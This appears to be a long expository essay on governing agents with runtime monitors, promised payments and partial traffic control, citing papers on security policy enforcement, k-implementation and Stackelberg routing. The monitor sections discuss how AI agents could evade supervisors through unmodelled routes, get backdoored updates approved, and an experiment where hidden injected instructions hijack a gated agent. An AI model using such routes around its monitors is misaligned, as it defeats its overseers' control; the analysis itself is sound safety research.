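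*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that watches a program's steps, and can stop the program just before any of them, can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can observe only the steps the program has already taken. If it stops a run, it does so after finitely many steps. It must also stop a run that has already broken the rule, even if later steps might repair the violation, because the program might end first. Every violation the monitor acts on must therefore occur within finitely many steps and count as a violation whatever happens later, as the definition of a safety property requires.

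A monitor that observes both file reads and messages can enforce the rule about them by recording only whether the program has read the file. Once the program has read it, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message. But no such monitor can ensure that a seller delivers what a customer has paid for. It can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver after receiving the money, but the seller may then do nothing. Supervisors have the same limitation, since even a nonblocking supervisor only keeps it possible to finish the task and can't make anyone finish it.

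Other rules fall outside the theory because a monitor sees only one run of a program. Whether the program reveals a secret, for example, may depend on what it would have done had the secret been different. The monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, but this also stops some harmless programs, and the strictest possible rule blocks every action.

Some safety properties cannot be enforced either. Schneider's example is a rule that limits how long anyone can wait for a resource. If the limit is counted in program steps, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the limit is reached, but this does not work for a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

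*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes this by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins even though it cannot prevent failures or ticks. It cannot enforce a rule that requires delivery within three time units of a request, because if no delivery comes, the rule is broken by a tick that the monitor cannot prevent.

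Basin and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions: an action that the monitor can observe but not prevent never turns an acceptable history into an unacceptable one, a computer can decide whether a finite history is acceptable, and the empty history is acceptable. The first condition is the central one, and it is the controllability condition in different notation. Earlier work on monitors had assumed that every action was controllable, which is why Schneider's result gave a necessary condition but not a sufficient one.

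### Edit automata

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can also change what a program does. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study monitors they call edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own.

A rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can only stop the program has no safe choice when the program tries to pay. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it stops the program, it may interrupt a run that was about to comply. An edit automaton can instead suppress the payment while the program continues as if it had gone through. If the confirmation comes, the automaton makes the payment and then lets the confirmation through. Otherwise, the payment never takes effect. Databases handle transactions in much the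 same way.

This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. At each of these points the automaton can release everything it has held back. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is a liveness property but not a renewal property. Suppose a program opens file 1, then file 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and so on. It eventually closes every file, but after the start at least one file is always open. An automaton that waited for all the files to be closed would hold back the whole run forever.

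More importantly for governance, some actions cannot be held back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs a reply. The monitor cannot pretend to have sent the email, because the reply has to come from someone outside, and it cannot take the email back after sending it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to AI agents that transfer money or call outside services. A gate that has to decide before each irreversible action, without interfering with any run that complies, can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one action with another. The payment rule is therefore enforceable only if the payment can wait.

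Inserting actions is useful even where suppressing them is not. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an edit automaton for agents that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. Among other things, the automaton prompts the user for confirmation before a high-risk operation, even if the agent has tried to approve the operation itself. "No high-risk operation without confirmation" is a safety property, so a simple gate could enforce it too, but the gate would have to wait for someone else to prompt the user, whereas the edit automaton inserts the prompt itself.

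### Agents with incentives

The event model has no payoffs. An event is either possible or not, and agents have no preferences between events. An economist may object that real agents, when blocked, will turn to actions the supervisor cannot block.

The objection does not apply to events in the model. A controllable set remains safe under every sequence of uncontrollable events, including the worst one a determined agent could choose. If the supervisor refuses all access to the customer records, an agent cannot leak them however much it would gain, which payments cannot guarantee.

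The objection is much stronger when the model is incomplete. An agent that is denied access to records may ask a colleague who has access to forward them. If the designer had included this event in the model, the calculation would have shown that refusing the agent's own request is not enough. If the designer forgot it, the guarantee does not cover that route. A forgotten route might do little harm when agents have no incentive to use it, because nobody happens to do so. But agents with something to gain will look for such routes, and they have more to gain from finding them when the supervisor blocks the known ones more effectively.

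Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. Gu and Zhu explicitly assume that every consequential action goes through the supervisor. An agent that calls the deployment service directly from a command line breaks this assumption. They suggest running the agent in an isolated environment and giving the necessary passwords only to a trusted intermediary.

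Designers also have to decide which of an agent's activities to monitor. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tracks an agent's calls to its tools, because its reasoning affects the outside world only through them. But one of those tools may be a command line, which lets an agent do almost anything. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, therefore infers what an agent is doing from the requests its programs make to the operating system. On two benchmarks, counting only runs whose actions it could model, Tether caught every violation and raised false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases. These are good results, but an agent with a reason to evade Tether would favour actions that the monitor cannot model.

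Agents can also do harm through events that the supervisor permits. Gu and Zhu's supervisor makes sure that no update goes live without human approval and that nobody uses the same approval twice, but it does not check whether the approved update contains a backdoor. Someone who wants to release malicious software will therefore try to get it approved.

Even when the guarantee holds, the agents' reactions affect how much enforcing it hinders them. In the original theory, a blocked event does not occur. An AI agent that receives a refusal usually tries something else, and each attempt takes another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that, as a result, the most permissive safe supervisor can hinder an agent more than a stricter one.

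In one example, an agent can go straight to its goal or first enter a room. The room is safe, but one of the two actions the agent can attempt inside is forbidden. Let a be the probability that the agent tries to enter the room, and b the probability that it attempts the forbidden action once inside. After a refusal, it chooses again with the same probabilities. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent in, and the agent then needs 1 + a/(1 − b) calls on average to reach the goal, counting refused ones. A stricter supervisor blocks entry to the room, and the average is 1/(1 − a) calls. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the agent needs an average of six calls under the permissive supervisor and two under the strict one.

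A designer who knows the agent's habits can use them to choose which safe actions to block along with the unsafe ones. Errors in the estimates of those habits do not make the system unsafe, because the supervisor only adds refusals, but they can waste calls. If a is really 0.99 and b is 0.01, shutting the room takes 100 calls instead of two. The estimates can also go out of date if the agent learns from interruptions and changes its habits.

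Records from unblocked runs are a poor guide to how much blocking a system will need. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when left alone. After a first block, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. The second system needs more blocking, but no amount of data from unblocked runs can distinguish it from the first.

Ray also ran an AI agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. The material the agent read contained hidden malicious instructions, and a small language model decided what the gate blocked. In 34 tasks, the instructions succeeded only without the gate, and in five they succeeded only with it. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stricter gate clearly prevented more harm than it caused, but in a larger set of runs it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks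 the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

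## What promised payments can achieve in a single game

An authority that can only promise money cannot rule out any outcome, but it can sometimes get the outcome it wants without spending anything. Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two agents that each choose one of two service providers, such as computers or communication lines. An agent gets a payoff of 6 if it has the fast provider to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of that provider's payoff.

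The agents get the highest total payoff, 10, when they choose different providers. Both ways of splitting up are Nash equilibria, but agents that cannot talk to each other may not know which one to expect. In a third equilibrium, each agent independently chooses the fast provider with probability 4/5. The agents then choose the same provider 68% of the time, and their average total payoff falls to 7.2.

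Suppose the authority promises to pay agent 1 an extra 10 if both agents choose the fast provider, and agent 2 an extra 10 if both choose the slow one.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs without promises | Payoffs with promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 3, 3 | 13, 3 |
| fast | slow | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| slow | fast | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| slow | slow | 2, 2 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 instead of 4, or 6 instead of 2). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider whatever agent 1 does (4 instead of 3, or 12 instead of 6). They therefore choose different providers, so neither promise falls due and the authority pays nothing.

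### The price of an outcome

One strategy dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the other agents do, and is sometimes better. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated strategies, which agents can do without guessing what the others will do. A set of promises is a k-implementation of an outcome if it leaves each agent only one undominated strategy, these strategies together produce the outcome, and the authority pays at most k when the agents play them.

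To find the lowest possible k for an outcome z, consider one agent, i, whose strategy in z is zᵢ. The authority has to make zᵢ dominate all of the agent's other strategies. Promising money for those would only make them more attractive, so every promise to this agent should be for playing zᵢ.

If the other agents also play their parts in z, the authority really has to pay what it promised for that case. The payment must at least match the most the agent could gain by switching to another strategy. If some other agent does not play its part, the authority can promise as much as it takes to make zᵢ the better choice. These promises cost nothing, because the other agents have dominant strategies too and will play their parts. The price of z is therefore the sum of the agents' largest gains from deviating alone:

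k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is agent i's payoff without promises, xᵢ is any strategy it could choose, and z₋ᵢ means that all the other agents play their strategies in z. The formula holds in every finite game in which each agent has at least two strategies.

No term in the sum can be negative, since an agent can always stay with zᵢ and gain nothing. The price is therefore zero exactly when no agent can gain by deviating alone, which means the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Getting both agents to use the fast provider would cost 1 + 1 = 2, because each could gain 1 by moving to the slow one.

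Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma also has a positive price. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which two bank robbers each get one year in prison if both stay silent and three years if both testify. If only one testifies, that robber goes free and the other gets four years. Testifying is the dominant strategy. When both are silent, each robber could save one year by testifying, so the price of mutual silence is the monetary equivalent of two years in prison. Their boss, Al Capone, promises each robber the equivalent of one year if both stay silent, and promises the equivalent of two years to a robber who stays silent while the other testifies. Both stay silent, Capone pays the equivalent of two years in total, and the robbers spend a combined two years in prison instead of six.

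Whether the payments are worthwhile depends on the game's payoffs. Suppose two agents each get 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator −2. Cooperation again costs the authority 2 (1 per agent), but it raises the agents' total payoff by only the same amount. An authority that could impose penalties might avoid this expense.

Promised payments can also bring about a harmful equilibrium at no cost. Eidenbenz and colleagues give the robbers a third option, to confess. If both confess, each gets four years, and neither can shorten their own sentence by changing strategy alone. The police chief promises a confessor two years off if the other robber testifies, and freedom plus some of the loot if the other stays silent. Both robbers then confess and serve eight years in total instead of six, and the chief never has to keep either promise.

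### What the authority needs to see

The authority must know the agents' payoffs to set the promises, and must see their actions to know whether it owes anything. Seeing their actions is not always enough. For instance, an authority may want agents to randomize, but it cannot tell from one choice whether an agent did so.

Monderer and Tennenholtz solve this problem by having the authority randomize. In the provider game, it could toss a coin. On heads it would recommend the fast provider to agent 1 and the slow one to agent 2, and on tails the reverse. It would also promise 4 to any agent that follows its recommendation when the other does not. Following the recommendation is then dominant, each agent gets 5 on average instead of one getting 6 and the other 4, and the authority still pays nothing. The method works for any correlated equilibrium, meaning any pattern of private recommendations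 that each agent wants to follow if it expects the others to follow theirs.

Private information is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that one agent privately learns which of two types of job it has, and the authority wants to secure an equilibrium in which that agent uses method U for type 1 and method D for type 2. If the other agent departs from this equilibrium in a certain way, U is worth 0 and D is worth 7 for type 1, while U is worth 5 and D is worth 4 for type 2. The authority sees only the method, so the payments it promises, x for U and y for D, cannot depend on the type. To make U the better choice for type 1, x must exceed y by at least 7, but to make D the better choice for type 2, y must exceed x by at least 1. No payments satisfy both conditions, so the authority cannot secure this equilibrium however much money it has.

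Some games have a structure that avoids the difficulty. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, bidders report what each bundle of goods is worth to them, and each winner pays for the loss it causes the others. With four goods there are 16 bundles, counting the empty one. To keep bids short, an authority might want everyone to bid as if the goods came only in two fixed pairs. It can see whether a bid fits this format, but not what the goods are really worth to the bidder. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the authority can secure this behaviour without paying anything, by promising a large sum to anyone who keeps to the format when someone else does not. The auction must never give a bidder goods that add nothing to the value of its bid, because otherwise a bidder may gain by misreporting values within the format.

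### Credibility and reserves

A voting game described on the Ethereum Blog (2015) illustrates both the use and the danger of unpaid promises. Users of a blockchain vote on whether a statement is true, and the system rewards those who vote with the majority. Suppose the statement is false, there are 101 voters, and the reward is 10. An attacker promises 11 to anyone who votes "true" if the majority votes "false". A "true" vote now earns 10 if the majority votes "true" and 11 if it does not, so everyone does at least as well by voting "true". If they all do, the vote gives the wrong answer and the attacker pays nothing. This is called a P + epsilon attack because the bribe is slightly more than the reward, P.

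The attacker still needs money. If 51 people vote "false" and 50 vote "true", the attacker owes 50 × 11 = 550, and voters who doubt that the attacker has this much may ignore the offer. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes the threat as coming from someone willing to commit a large enough sum. Holding money in reserve is an ongoing cost to the authority, even if it never pays anyone.

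In a pilot by Kleros, which runs juries on a blockchain, jurors decided whether submitted images showed a "doge". Some people who submitted images wrote offers on them to share their winnings with jurors who voted their way, but these offers won few votes. Kleros attributes this to jurors having to trust the briber to pay, since no smart contract (a program on the blockchain that makes payments automatically) guaranteed the money. That is plausible, though jurors may also have refused because they were honest.

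Learning agents may never notice even a believable promise if it never falls due, so an authority may have to pay them repeatedly.

### Collusion and mistakes

Large promised payments give agents a reason to collude. With promises of 10 in the provider game, both agents can agree to use the fast provider. Agent 1 then collects 13 and agent 2 collects 3, for a total of 16 instead of 10. If agent 1 gives 5 of its 13 to agent 2, each has 8, and the authority has to pay the 10 it did not expect to spend.

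Smaller promises avoid this. A promise of 2 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2 still makes the desired choices dominant, but the agents' total is only 8 if they both use the fast provider and 9 if they both use the slow one. Smaller promises also reduce what the authority pays when an agent makes a mistake. If agent 2 chooses the fast provider by accident 5% of the time, the authority pays 0.5 per game on average with a promise of 10 to agent 1, and 0.1 with a promise of 2. But the authority has to know the agents' payoffs more precisely when promises are smaller. With a promise of 2, agent 1 will stick to the fast provider only if having the slow one to itself is worth no more than 5, compared with 13 for a promise of 10.

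Promising less does not solve the attacker's problem in the voting game, because any bribe above the reward lets the voters profit by splitting their votes. If they agree to split 51 to 50, they receive 51 × 10 + 50 × 11 = 1,060 in total, compared with 1,010 if they all vote "true".

But colluding agents have to trust one another. In the provider game, agent 2 gets only 3 if agent 1 keeps the money, and would have done better with the slow provider. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, exploit such distrust. In their example, three pirates share 300 coins equally unless exactly two of them defect, in which case those two take 150 each. Two pirates therefore gain by defecting together, though none gains by defecting alone. The designer adds an action, "betray", which lets one of two plotters take all 300 coins if the other defects. They prove that suitable new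 actions can protect any equilibrium in a game with bounded payoffs against groups whose members are free to double-cross each other. But the new actions can also impose losses, so adding them requires more power than promising money.

### When agents make promises too

Monderer and Tennenholtz left open what happens when several parties make promises. The agents might make the promises themselves, which can be cheaper than relying on an outsider. In the prisoner's dilemma where cooperation cost the authority 2, each agent can promise to pay the other 1 for cooperating. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium, and the two payments cancel out.

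But an agent can also use a promise to improve its own position at the others' expense. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example with two drivers heading towards each other. The best outcome is for driver 1 to swerve and driver 2 to go straight, with payoffs of 1 and 2. If only driver 2 swerves, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and if both go straight, they lose 10 each. Driver 1 promises to pay driver 2 20 if driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Driver 1 would then lose 19 in that outcome, which is worse than losing 10 in a crash, so going straight becomes dominant for driver 1 and driver 2 does best to swerve. Driver 1 never pays, and the total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

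Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to let agents promise only small payments in each round, and to continue only while everyone consents. In one of their games, two agents get 0 each if both choose A, 10 and −3 if both choose B, and −2 each if they choose differently. In each of six rounds, agent 1 promises to pay agent 2 one more unit if both choose B, until that outcome is worth 4 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. If either departs from the plan, the promises stop and both play A. No single round can change the payoffs enough to stop both choosing A from being an equilibrium, so the threat to return to it remains believable.

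### Accepting several outcomes

An authority that would accept any of several good outcomes can save money by not insisting on one of them. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game in which securing a particular one of four outcomes costs 11, whichever one it is, but ensuring that the agents reach one of the four costs only 2.

The best promises are much harder to find for a set of outcomes than for a single outcome. With fifty agents and two actions each, the price formula for a single outcome needs only fifty comparisons. For a set, the authority also has to decide which acceptable strategy should dominate each unacceptable one, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

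Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Eidenbenz and colleagues found an error in the proof. They also found that an algorithm for a supposedly easier version, in which every acceptable strategy must remain undominated, could overpay. In one game it spent 5 when 3 was enough.

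Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, correctly proved that the problem is hard for games with six players. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, proved that it is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero, and that the supposedly easier version is NP-hard too. These results concern the worst case, so an authority may still find good promises in a particular game, but it cannot count on a method that is fast for every game.

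### Paying companies to choose different AI agents

Companies play a game when they choose which AI agents to deploy, because how well one company's agent does depends on which agents the others choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, apply promised payments to this choice. In one example, two companies choose models to negotiate a contract, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool strengthens company 2's bargaining position but costs money to run. In equilibrium, both companies choose cheap models, company 2 uses the tool, and each company gets 3.90.

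Without the tool, the payoffs would be 4.62 and 3.85, a total of 8.47 instead of 7.80. Madmon and Tennenholtz get this result by banning the tool. Under the price formula, a payment of 0.05 would also work, because company 1 has no reason to deviate and company 2 would gain only 0.05 by using the tool. To get both companies to use expensive models without the tool, the authority would have to pay 1.74, and the total payoff would be 8.14, only 0.34 above the equilibrium.

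Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a game from data on 13 language models bargaining with one another. They calculated that a platform would raise the companies' total payoff by about 30% if it recommended a pair of models and gave companies vouchers for following the recommendation. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original total. The platform has to pay here because some companies would otherwise gain by ignoring its recommendation. No real company received a voucher, and the models are now old, so the percentages mainly show that the method can be worthwhile.

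A platform that already charges for computing or access to models could offer these vouchers in the form of discounts. If companies run open-source models on their own machines, there may be nobody who can pay them or check which model they used.

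## Directing a fraction of the agents

An authority that operates some of the agents itself does not need to pay them or check what they do. A taxi company can set the routes of its driverless cars, and an internet provider can choose paths for part of the data crossing its network. The authority first routes a share α of the traffic, and each remaining driver then takes whichever route is fastest. Researchers call this Stackelberg routing, after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others respond. Swamy points out in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* that it requires no money and no communication with the drivers who choose their own routes.

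In Pigou's example, drivers choose between a wide road with a constant delay of 1 and a narrow road with a delay of x, the share of drivers on it. Directing even a small share of the drivers reduces the total delay. If the authority sends a share α to the wide road, the others all take the narrow one, and the total delay is α + (1 − α)². A share of 0.1 lowers the total from 1 to 0.91, and a share of 0.5 achieves the optimum of 0.75.

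Now suppose the narrow road takes 2x hours. Selfish drivers split evenly, since both roads then take an hour, and the total delay is again 1. The total delay is lowest when only a quarter of the drivers take the narrow road, which gives 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875.

| Share sent to the wide road | Others who choose the wide road | Traffic on the narrow road | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
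| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Here the authority can direct half of all drivers without changing the traffic on either road. Each driver it sends to the wide road replaces a selfish driver, who takes the narrow road instead.

Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis (2005), in *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games*, prove that directing some of the drivers on any set of parallel roads leaves traffic unchanged if the authority puts no more traffic on each road than selfish drivers would. Suppose road i carries nᵢ drivers when everyone is selfish, and the authority assigns sᵢ ≤ nᵢ drivers to it. If nᵢ − sᵢ of the other drivers take each road i, every road carries the same traffic as before. All the roads in use are then equally fast and no unused road is faster, so none of these other drivers wants to switch. Kaporis and colleagues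 assume that delays strictly increase with traffic, which makes this equilibrium the only one.

### How large a share is enough?

To have any effect, then, the authority must put more traffic on some road than selfish drivers would. It should choose a road they underuse, meaning one that carries less traffic than it would in the optimum. Swamy reports that Sharma and Williamson studied the smallest share that can reduce total delay on parallel roads with linear delays (of the form ax + b). This threshold is the smallest amount of selfish traffic on any underused road. It is 0 when the narrow road takes x hours, because selfish drivers leave the wide road empty, and 0.5 when the narrow road takes 2x.

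Reaching the optimum usually requires directing a larger share of the drivers, which Kaporis and colleagues compute with a simple algorithm. It fills every underused road to its optimal level, removes those roads from the problem, and calculates how the remaining drivers would divide themselves among the remaining roads. It repeats these steps until the drivers' selfish choices are optimal on the roads that are left.

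Their example has five computers that share one unit of jobs. A computer with capacity c and load x takes 1/(c − x) time per job, so delays rise sharply as its load nears its capacity.

| Capacity | Selfish load | Optimal load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.452 | 0.402 |
| 0.40 | 0.252 | 0.238 |
| 0.30 | 0.152 | 0.160 |
| 0.24 | 0.092 | 0.115 |
| 0.20 | 0.052 | 0.086 |

Selfish users underuse the three smallest computers, so the algorithm fills these with a total of 0.360. The remaining users would then send about 0.220 to the computer with capacity 0.40. That computer had too many jobs at first and now has too few, so the algorithm fills it as well. Only the largest computer is left, and the authority has directed 0.598 of all the jobs.

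That is a lot of control for a small gain, since the average delay falls only about 7%, from 6.76 to 6.30. But the authority can get most of the gain with much less control. Roughgarden proposed a strategy called Largest Latency First, where "latency" means delay. The authority computes the optimal routing for all the traffic and ranks the roads by their delay under that routing. It then fills the slowest road to its optimal level, then the next slowest, until it has assigned all the traffic it controls. It starts with the slowest roads because selfish drivers will use the fast ones anyway.

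In the example, the smallest computers are the slowest in the optimum. Filling them in order gives these results:

| Share directed | Computers filled | Average delay | Part of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052 or less | none | 6.76 | 0% |
| 0.086 | the smallest | 6.59 | 36% |
| 0.200 | the two smallest | 6.46 | 65% |
| 0.360 | the three smallest | 6.36 | 88% |
| 0.598 | all but the largest | 6.30 | 100% |

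Once the authority controls 36% of the jobs, directing another 24% produces only an eighth of the saving. An authority that has to pay for control should probably stop well before the optimum.

### Guarantees on parallel roads

Roughgarden proved that with Largest Latency First, the price of anarchy on parallel roads is at most 1/α for any delays and at most 4/(3 + α) for linear ones. Both bounds are tight, meaning some roads come arbitrarily close to them. The roads with delays 1 and 2x meet the linear bound at α = 1/2, since directing half the traffic leaves the total delay at 1, which is 4/(3 + 1/2) = 8/7 of the optimum.

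Steeper delays are worse. Suppose the narrow road takes (2x)ᵖ hours, with p very large. Selfish drivers still split evenly, and directing half of them still changes nothing. But if slightly fewer than half the drivers took the narrow road, it would have almost no delay, so the optimal total is a little over 1/2. The ratio therefore approaches 2, which is 1/α.

Without any control, steep delays can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Directing a tenth of the traffic limits it to 10, but that is a weak guarantee in practice. Swamy gives a better bound for small shares. If the price of anarchy for some class of delays is ρ without control, an authority that directs a share α of the traffic can reduce it to at most α + (1 − α)ρ on parallel roads. For delays that grow no faster than x⁴, ρ is about 2.15, and a share of 0.1 lowers the bound to about 2.04.

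The authority may also struggle to work out the best use of its share. Roughgarden showed that this problem is NP-hard even for parallel roads with linear delays, although Kaporis and colleagues' algorithm quickly finds the share needed for the optimum. The difficulty arises when the authority controls too little to reach the optimum and must decide which roads to leave underused. For parallel roads, Kumar and Marathe found a method that comes as close to the best strategy as desired, though getting closer takes more computation.

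*Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (2026) models a system that repeatedly chooses which of several modes of operation should control a vehicle, without knowing each mode's estimate of the traffic. Finding the system's best strategy is again at least NP-hard.

A small change in the authority's plan can also change which routes the other drivers use. Total delay may therefore stay flat and then suddenly start to fall, as it does at a share of 0.5 in the first table. Algorithms that follow the slope of the total can fail at such points. Masiha, Elahi and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games*, avoid slopes by trying small changes in random directions, computing the drivers' new equilibrium each time, and moving towards the better results. Their algorithm sets tolls, capacities or incentives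 instead of routes. On real road networks, it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method that relied on slopes. It approaches a setting that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best one.

### Networks where no share is enough

Roads that branch and rejoin give selfish drivers more ways to undo the authority's work. Swamy proves that the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/α, where α is the share of traffic the authority directs, in series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining roads or smaller networks end to end or side by side. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer prove in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* that no such bound holds for networks in general. For every share below 1, there are networks on which the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of junctions, whatever strategy the authority uses.

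For α = 1/2, their network has a main road that passes through k bottlenecks, each with no delay as long as it carries at most a quarter of the traffic. It also has k side streets, each taking an hour. In a good routing, a quarter of the traffic uses the main road and the other three quarters spread out over the side streets, for a total delay of 3/4.

But a driver on a side street can cut through one of the bottlenecks instead. This is worthwhile as long as the bottleneck takes less than an hour, and its delay reaches an hour only when all the traffic from that side street has cut through. The authority must therefore control all the traffic on a side street to keep its bottleneck clear. The side streets carry three quarters of the traffic and the authority controls only half, so it can protect at most two thirds of the bottlenecks. The drivers on the main road, a quarter of the total, then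 spend an hour at each of the other k/3 bottlenecks. Very steep delays at the entrances stop drivers from spreading out in some other way.

The total delay is therefore at least about 1/4 × k/3 = k/12, or k/9 times that of the good routing. With 90 bottlenecks the ratio is 10. An authority with three quarters of the traffic could achieve the good routing on this network, but Bonifaci and colleagues can build another on which that share is not enough. For any share α of the traffic, they can build a network where the ratio is at least about k(1 − α)²/(1 + α)². When α is 0.9, a ratio of 10 takes about 3,600 bottlenecks.

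The result rules out a general guarantee, but it depends on delays that rise almost vertically, so directing traffic may still help on ordinary networks. With linear delays, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 even without control, and a strategy called SCALE lowers that bound on any network. Under SCALE, the authority computes the optimal routing and directs a share α of the traffic on each route. Bonifaci and colleagues prove that this gives a tight bound of (1 + √(1 − α))²/(1 + 2√(1 − α)).

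| Share directed | Parallel roads, any delays | Parallel roads, linear delays | Any network, linear delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

SCALE wastes some of its control on roads that selfish drivers would use anyway. When it controls half the traffic on two roads with delays of 1 and x, where x is the fraction of all drivers on the second road, it sends a quarter of all drivers to each road. The total delay is then 0.8125, compared with 0.75 under Largest Latency First.

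These bounds assume that every car adds equally to congestion. Automated cars may add less because they can follow one another closely, but this difference can make selfish routing less efficient relative to the optimum. If an automated car adds half as much delay as a human-driven one, the known bound for selfish routing with linear delays rises from 4/3 to 2. In *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, Kolarich and Mehr (2022) adapt SCALE to such traffic and derive a bound for it.

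For arbitrary delays, Bonifaci and colleagues show that an authority directing a fraction α of the traffic can keep the total delay no higher than the best possible total for 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. This factor is 2 without control, 1.5 when the authority directs three quarters of the traffic, and 1 when it directs all of it. The authority computes the optimal routing for the larger amount of traffic and sends its share along those routes in the same proportions.

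The comparison is easier to interpret for delays like those of the five computers. With such delays, an authority that directs three quarters of the jobs and increases every computer's capacity by 50% does at least as well as one that directs all the jobs on the original computers, so extra capacity can make up for missing control. But the guarantee is weak on the network with the bottlenecks, because additional traffic there would greatly increase delays even with perfect routing.

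### When altruistic cars make traffic worse

An authority could program its cars to choose routes altruistically instead of giving each car a route. Such a car counts its own travel time plus the delay it causes others. On a road that takes x hours, for example, it counts 2x. Traffic reaches the optimum if every car does this, but congestion can get worse if only some do.

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives an example with two units of traffic and three parallel roads. In its simplest version, the roads take 2 hours, x hours and 1 hour, where x is the amount of traffic on the second road. Half the drivers cannot use the one-hour road. When everyone is selfish, these drivers all take the x road and the others take the one-hour road. Every trip takes an hour, so the total delay is 2, the lowest possible.

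Now suppose the drivers who cannot use the one-hour road become altruistic. Each counts using the x road as two hours of delay, so the two-hour road seems just as good (and would seem better if it were slightly faster). But when they move there to make room, selfish drivers from the one-hour road take their places. The x road is as full as before, and the altruists have doubled their travel time without saving time for anyone else, which raises the total delay to 3.

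In another of Hill and Brown's networks, all drivers have the same routes available, but one possible combination of road segments is closed to everyone. Making half the traffic altruistic raises the total delay from 4 to 5. Hill and Brown also prove that on series-parallel networks, replacing selfish drivers with altruistic ones never increases the total delay if everyone can use every route that the roads make possible.

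On other networks, even a few altruists can increase total delay. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) give an example with six roads, where total delay rises as altruists are added, until they make up about 5% of the traffic. The first altruists take a slow direct road that nobody used before, and they lose more time than they save the others once the selfish drivers have readjusted. Yi and Wei derive a test that an authority can use to check a network with linear delays for this problem before it introduces the cars. They also show that altruists make no difference if all routes take equally long when empty and all delays grow with the same power of traffic, because selfish routing is then already optimal.

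An authority that anticipates how the others will respond can avoid this harm. It can always send its cars where they would go if they were selfish, which leaves the total delay unchanged, and do otherwise only when it expects an improvement. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) distinguishes such a leader from a fleet that chooses its routes at the same time as the other drivers, and from one that routes myopically. Altruistic cars that take everyone else's routes as given are not leaders in this sense. Yi and Wei prove that, when delays are linear or curve upwards, a single controller that routes all the altruistic cars but still takes the other routes as given produces the same equilibria as individual altruism.

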